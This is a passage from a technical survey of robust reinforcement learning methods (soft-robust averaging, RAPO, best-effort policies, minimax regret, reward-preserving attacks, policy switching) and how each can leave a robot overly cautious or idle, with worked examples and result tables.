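When the gradients of the two terms conflict, Nie and colleagues remove from each gradient the part that opposes the other. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, nothing remains and the policy does not change. This could stop a robot from gradually becoming idle, but it could also keep an idle robot idle. The convergence proof covers only the pure worst-case objective with exact values, so it does not show how often either happens in practice.

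### Averaging over models

Several objectives keep the set of possible models but give the worst one less weight. The parcel robot from earlier earns 4 by walking and $10 - 20p$ by running, where $p$ is its chance of slipping. If the designer considers slip probabilities of 5%, 10% and 31%, running earns 9, 8 or 3.8. A robot that maximises its worst-case return walks, since 3.8 is less than 4, but one that weights the models equally runs, since running earns 6.9 on average.

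Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, call the averaging objective soft-robust. They trained agents on nine simulated tasks, using three altered models of each task, such as three different lengths for a pole the agent had to balance. They then tested the agents on alterations absent from training. The soft-robust agents did better than ordinary ones on every task except Cheetah, but did not outperform the agents trained for the worst case.

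The worst-case objective therefore did not cause harmful caution in these experiments, perhaps because all three models were realistic. However, it did lead one walking robot to drag a leg instead of using a regular gait.

### Giving harmful models more weight

A designer can also choose something between the average and the worst case. RAPO, the method in Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, gives model $k$ the weight

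$$w_k \propto \rho_k\, e^{-\beta h_k}$$

Here $\rho_k$ is the original weight of model $k$, and $h_k$ estimates how well the current policy performs under that model. When $\beta = 0$, the weights don't change. As $\beta$ rises, the models under which the policy performs worst receive more weight.

For the three slip probabilities above, $\beta = 0.2$ gives the most slippery floor a weight of 56% and lowers the weighted return of running to 5.8. The robot still runs, and it starts to walk only when $\beta$ exceeds about 0.8. In RAPO, the designer limits how far the weights may move, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the algorithm finds the matching $\beta$.

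RAPO also makes the outcome of each step more pessimistic. Instead of searching over every allowed transition rule, it solves an equivalent problem, called the dual, with a single unknown $\eta$:

$$\min_{p:\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_p[V] \;=\; \max_{\eta>0}\left\{-\frac{1}{\eta}\log \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big] - \frac{\epsilon}{\eta}\right\}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the estimated distribution over next states and $V$ is their value. Kim and Sreenath call $\eta$ the dual temperature. Suppose a step leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to one worth 0 otherwise. The expected value is 9 and the worst case is 0. With $\epsilon = 0.073$, the best $\eta$ is about 0.1. The probability of the bad outcome then rises from 10% to 23%, and the robust value is 7.7. A neural network predicts $\eta$ for each state and action, which is faster than solving for it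 each time.

Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated drone carrying a load on a cable. During training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kilograms and the cable was up to half a metre long. The harder test doubled both, as well as the random forces on the drone. The errors below are distances between the load's intended and actual positions, only in episodes without a crash.

| Training method | Error in familiar conditions (cm) | Error in harder conditions (cm) | Crashes in harder conditions |
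|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| PPO with randomly varied models | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| Training on the worst models (EPOpt) | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Training against an adversary (RARL) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| RAPO | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

RAPO was nearly as accurate as PPO in familiar conditions and much better in harder ones. A drone that hovered in one place could not have followed the path this closely, so inaction does not explain the result. The crash rates are less certain. The paper bases them on 20 episodes, but rates of 12% and 16% would not give whole numbers of crashes. If RAPO did complete all 20 episodes, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

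Kim and Sreenath show that the difference between clean and robust value grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. This limits the gap, but both values could still be low.

### Choosing among equally robust policies

A purely worst-case objective cannot choose between policies with the same worst case, as in the earlier example of the delivery robot. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) describes an example with two states, only one of which gives a reward. From the other state, the agent can choose between two actions, which reach the rewarding state with probability $\xi$ and $2\xi$ respectively. The true $\xi$ is between 0 and 0.5.

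If $\xi$ is 0, neither action ever leads to a reward, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0. If $\xi$ is 0.25 and the discount factor is 0.9, always taking the first action earns 2.9 and always taking the second earns 4.5. The second policy is at least as good under every model.

Among the policies with the best worst-case performance, Abate and colleagues look for one such that no other policy does at least as well under every model and better under at least one. They prove that such a policy always exists if the uncertainty set is defined separately for each state. Finding one takes little more computation than ordinary robust planning.

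This rule would make an idle robot move if trying does not make its worst case any worse. It would not change the parcel robot's choice when walking guarantees 4 and running guarantees 3.8, because the two are not tied. Exact ties may also be rare when a neural network estimates the values, since a tiny error can make standing still look slightly better.

### Measuring regret against the best policy

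A worst-case objective treats a low return as equally bad whether or not a better one was possible. Minimax regret compares the policy with the best policy for each model. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the preferred policy as the one whose largest shortfall is smallest:

$$\min_\pi \max_{M} \Big[J_M(\pi^*_M) - J_M(\pi)\Big]$$

Here $J_M$ is the return under model $M$, and $\pi^*_M$ is the best policy for that model. Minimax regret penalises an idle agent whenever another policy could have earned much more. Robustness regret instead compares a policy with its own clean return, so it is zero for an idle agent.

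Suppose the parcel robot's slip probability could be anything from 0 to 0.31. If it walks and the floor is dry, it earns 4 when it could have earned 10, a regret of 6. If it runs and the floor is as slippery as possible, it earns 3.8 when it could have earned 4, a regret of 0.2. The robot therefore runs under minimax regret, but walks under the worst-case objective because 4 is more than 3.8.

*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) proposes minimising maximum regret as a less conservative alternative to optimising worst-case return, but its algorithm does not always compute the true maximum regret. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) corrects the proposition that it did, and notes that finding a policy's maximum regret is NP-hard even if the uncertainty in each state is independent.

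Minimax regret can still justify waiting. In the two-sided task, suppose the sensor is either always right or always reversed. An agent that follows a reversed sensor earns −1 when it could have earned 1, so its regret is 2. Waiting has a regret of 1 in both cases, and no policy has a lower maximum regret.

### Keeping the task possible under attack

Adversarial training can fail when the attacks become so strong that no action helps, even if they strengthen gradually. Some researchers therefore restrict the adversary to attacks under which the agent can still achieve a good return.

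*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) limits the adversary to environments where a policy trained specifically for that environment could reach a set minimum return. The designer usually doesn't know which environments qualify, so the adversary has to learn this during training. The experiments used environments where the researchers could calculate which ones qualified.

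*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar rule to each state and action. Under an attack, the best achievable return must exceed the worst-case return by at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between the worst-case and clean returns. If the best policy can earn 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, $\alpha = 0.6$ requires that a policy can still earn at least 68 under the attack.

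The agent switches to a safer route roughly when the gain in worst-case return exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in clean return. At $\alpha = 0.6$, the gain has to be about 1.5 times the loss. In one small grid world with a large uncertainty set, the ordinary robust policy avoided the path to the goal altogether, while the policy with $\alpha = 0.3$ reached the goal.

For a larger task, the method trains a network to estimate the return under different attack strengths. It looks for the strongest attack that satisfies the rule in the current state, then samples strengths that mostly stay below that limit. The researchers took a competent simulated Half-Cheetah and continued training it under attacks on its observations. The best agent, with $\alpha = 0.6$, achieved higher returns than agents trained with constant or random attack strengths, both with and without an attack in testing.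 The evidence is promising but comes from one robot and three random seeds.

The method may depend heavily on starting with a competent robot. The best possible policy is unknown, so the network instead estimates the return that a slightly older copy of the agent can get. If that copy stands still and gets the same return under every attack, even the strongest attack appears harmless. The method could then keep using strong attacks on a robot that most needs weaker ones.

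A more basic problem is that both rules depend only on whether a specialist could succeed. They therefore allow the reversed sensor described earlier, even though an agent that does not know whether its sensor is reversed may have good reason to wait.

### Switching between a precise and a robust policy

A robot can use different policies at different times. In *Energy-Based Policy Orchestration*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a humanoid one policy for general use and another trained with stronger pushes and heavier loads on its wrists. With the second policy, the robot survived more disturbances but followed commands less accurately.

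For each policy, the EPO system estimates the probability that the robot will stay upright for the next second and the probability that, if it does, it will reach its target within a set tolerance. It favours the policy with the higher product of the two. It can also adjust the command it gives each policy, for example by slightly changing the requested speed. It normally switches only after the other policy has accumulated a large enough advantage, which prevents constant switching, but it can switch sooner if the robot seems likely to fall under the current policy.

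The table shows the simulation results. Tracking error is relative to the allowed tolerance, so anything below 1 is acceptable. Survival is an average over normal commands, abrupt command changes and strong pushes.

| Task and method | Tracking error | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Walking, robust policy only | 0.568 | 97.7% |
| Walking, EPO with two policies | 0.542 | 96.8% |
| Standing, learned scheduler with four policies | 0.461 | 98.3% |
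| Standing, EPO with four policies | 0.420 | 97.7% |

EPO reduced the walking error by about 5% but lowered survival by 0.9 percentage points. In one standing test, it switched from a precise policy to a robust one within 40 milliseconds of a push and switched back about half a second later.

The estimate of whether the robot would stay upright was essential. When Ye and colleagues selected policies only by how well they would reach the target, survival after a push fell from 96.4% to 78.9% while walking and from 95.3% to 58.6% while standing. Evidence from the real robot is limited. In five trials with gentle pushes, a precise standing policy recovered four times, and the robust policy and EPO each recovered all five times.

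Switching between policies can itself become too cautious, as the comparison with a learned scheduler shows. Given two policies, the scheduler used only the robust one in 56% of episodes. That policy could still walk, so the robot lost only some precision. If the robust policy had stood still instead, the same tendency would have left the robot idle.

### Comparing the approaches

A floor based on a competent policy works well with a penalty on lost value. The floor prevents a large loss of return, and the penalty leaves the agent free to react where reacting is harmless. Neither can correct an uncertainty set that includes impossible dangers. The table's last column describes how each approach could still produce an idle robot.

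| Approach | Guarantee | Main extra computing | Remaining route to inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward floor | Near-best return if the base algorithm converges, but only locally if it finds a local optimum | A penalty and a multiplier | The first solution is already idle |
| Noise disadvantage | No convergence proof | Estimates of each action's value | An idle policy has no penalty, so a floor is needed |
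| Clean and worst-case value combined | Convergence for the pure worst case with exact values | A second value network and a search for the worst action | Idling has the best combined value, or opposing gradients block improvement |
| Soft-robust averaging | Estimates for a fixed policy converge with exact calculations | Next states from several models | Moving does badly on average |
| Best-effort policy | Best worst case, with no policy at least as good everywhere and better somewhere | Slightly more than robust planning | Idling has a strictly better worst case |
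| RAPO | A limit on the gap between clean and robust value | Simulating many models | A large budget gives harmful cases too much weight |
| Minimax regret | Smallest maximum shortfall, if solved exactly | NP-hard in general | Moving could lose more than waiting |
| Reward-preserving attacks | Part of the return stays attainable, if the value estimates are exact | Extra value networks and a search over attack strengths | The reference policy is idle |
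| Policy switching | A near-best choice if the estimated probabilities are accurate | Training several policies, plus 12 to 24 milliseconds to adjust and compare them | The only policy that seems safe is an idle one |
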